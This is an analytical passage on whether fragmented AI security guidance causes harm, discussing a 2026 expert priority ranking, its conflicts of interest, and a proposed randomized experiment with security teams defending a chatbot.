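Experts' priorities give some indication of how much they think fragmentation matters. In July 2026, the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations published a ranked agenda, *AI Security Priorities*. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) began with interviews, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects. Seven more experts rated how difficult each project would be.

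The agenda ranks projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Cost-effectiveness here combines a project's importance with the effort it needs and how much other people are already doing about it. These are the rankings closest to the work of shared frameworks:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information and incidents | 2 | 6 |
| Rules for what agents may do | 3 | Not in top ten |
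| Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 7 | Not in top ten |
| Risk management framework for agents | 10 | 4 |
| A single hub for trusted tools and guidance | Not in top ten | 1 |
| Specifications for red teaming | Not in top ten | 2 |
| Plans for responding to incidents | Not in top ten | 3 |
| Security standards | Not in top ten | 7 |
| Standard terminology | Not in top ten | 9 |

The experts evidently thought a common vocabulary was worth having because it would take fairly few resources, but they didn't consider it one of the ten most important tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that conflicting definitions are a major cause of incidents. However, they ranked a hub first, which suggests that fragmentation does matter, because a hub's purpose is to bring scattered knowledge together. A hub would help people find guidance without requiring anyone to merge or rewrite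 it.

The rankings need some caution because they come from only fourteen people, and inviting a few different participants could have changed the order. Terminology may also have scored lower on cost-effectiveness because NIST, OWASP and others were already working on it. The agenda's rankings also contain at least one mistake, since its table puts a national strategy for deterring attacks first in importance, but the chapter on that strategy labels it tenth.

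Gekker and colleagues also disclose their conflicts of interest in detail. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits. The company helped design the interviews and the workshop, and it could gain customers if the field adopted the agenda's proposals on red teaming, audits and standards. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND sensibly had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the method or the recommendations, but reviewers who arrive at the end can't change who attended the workshop or which projects it discussed.

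Gekker and colleagues make a version of the fragmentation argument. They write that without agreed standards, each organisation has to assess AI security on its own, which duplicates work and leaves gaps for attackers, but they give no incident as an example. They also say that organisations may delay or never adopt available fixes because of cost, limited staff or the difficulty of fitting them into existing systems. These practice gaps would remain under a single standard.

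Their advice on verifying compliance is more useful. A rule to "adequately protect" model weights gives an auditor nothing definite to check. Gekker and colleagues would replace it with specific, measurable requirements for encryption, access and network separation. A monitoring standard would similarly state how quickly monitoring must detect an attack, how many false alarms are acceptable and how much of the system it must cover.

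Three basic tasks are still listed as future work for RAND's higher security levels: deciding when each level applies, which controls satisfy it and how an organisation can prove compliance. There is therefore no agreed test for a company's claim to have reached level 3.

They also warn that teams within one company can interpret an ambiguous standard differently. A single vague rule can therefore produce inconsistent protection even without fragmentation.

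### A study that could isolate the effect

To measure the effect of fragmentation, researchers would have to change how guidance is divided up without changing what it recommends. Comparing a 20-page guide with a pile of 52 documents would not be enough, because the guide is also shorter. An experiment could instead randomly assign teams of security engineers to four groups:

| Group | What the team receives |
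|---|---|
| A | General security guidance, with nothing specific to AI |
| B | Group A's material, plus several AI frameworks as published |
| C | Group A's material, plus one document with all the controls from B, in consistent terms |
| D | Group A's material, plus a short list of the most important controls from C |

Each team would spend two days securing an identical copy of a customer chatbot with access to email and a database. The researchers would plant faults in the chatbot beforehand, then attack the finished systems to see which faults remained. Comparing B with A would show whether AI guidance helps, comparing C with B would show the effect of fragmentation, and comparing D with C would show whether teams mainly need less to read.

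The choice of faults matters as much as the groups. Some should be basic, such as a server without a login, which every framework covers. Others should be faults that only one framework mentions or that frameworks treat differently, such as the different descriptions of DNS rebinding in CoSAI's paper and *MCP-38*. If fragmentation does harm, the merged document should help much more with the second kind. The researchers could calculate

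F = (C₂ − B₂) − (C₁ − B₁)

where C and B are the shares of faults that the two groups fix, 1 stands for basic faults and 2 for faults on which the frameworks differ. Suppose that the merged document raises the share of basic faults fixed from 68 to 70 percent, and the share of the others from 40 to 60 percent. F would then be 18 percentage points, which would be good evidence for SANS's argument. If F were close to zero but group C still did better overall, the merged document might simply be easier to read.

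The experiment would need a fair number of teams. If teams' scores typically vary by 20 percentage points (one standard deviation), the number needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 63

The four groups would need about 250 teams in total, and more to estimate F precisely. Researchers could start with groups B and C to save money.

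Teams should be free to use the AI assistants they use at work. These assistants can read and compare dozens of documents in minutes, so banning them would make fragmentation look like more of a burden than it is today. Some teams could also work in pairs, one as the model's developer and the other as its deployer, to test whether a merged document prevents responsibility gaps, where each team leaves the same control to the other.

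A two-day laboratory study can't reproduce a real company's budget or deadlines, so researchers would also need evidence from actual incidents. Drift is an unusually good case to study because hundreds of customers used the same product and faced the same attackers. Researchers could interview samples of customers that lost data and customers that the attackers tried and failed to breach. They could ask both groups what guidance they had followed, whether they knew about restricting tokens and who they thought was responsible. If the customers that lost data more often described confusing or contradictory advice, that would support SANS, although people who have suffered a breach may remember the advice less favorably.

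For future incidents, SAFE could ask on its reporting form which frameworks the team had used and why the control was missing. The form should let people answer that they knew what to do but ran out of time.
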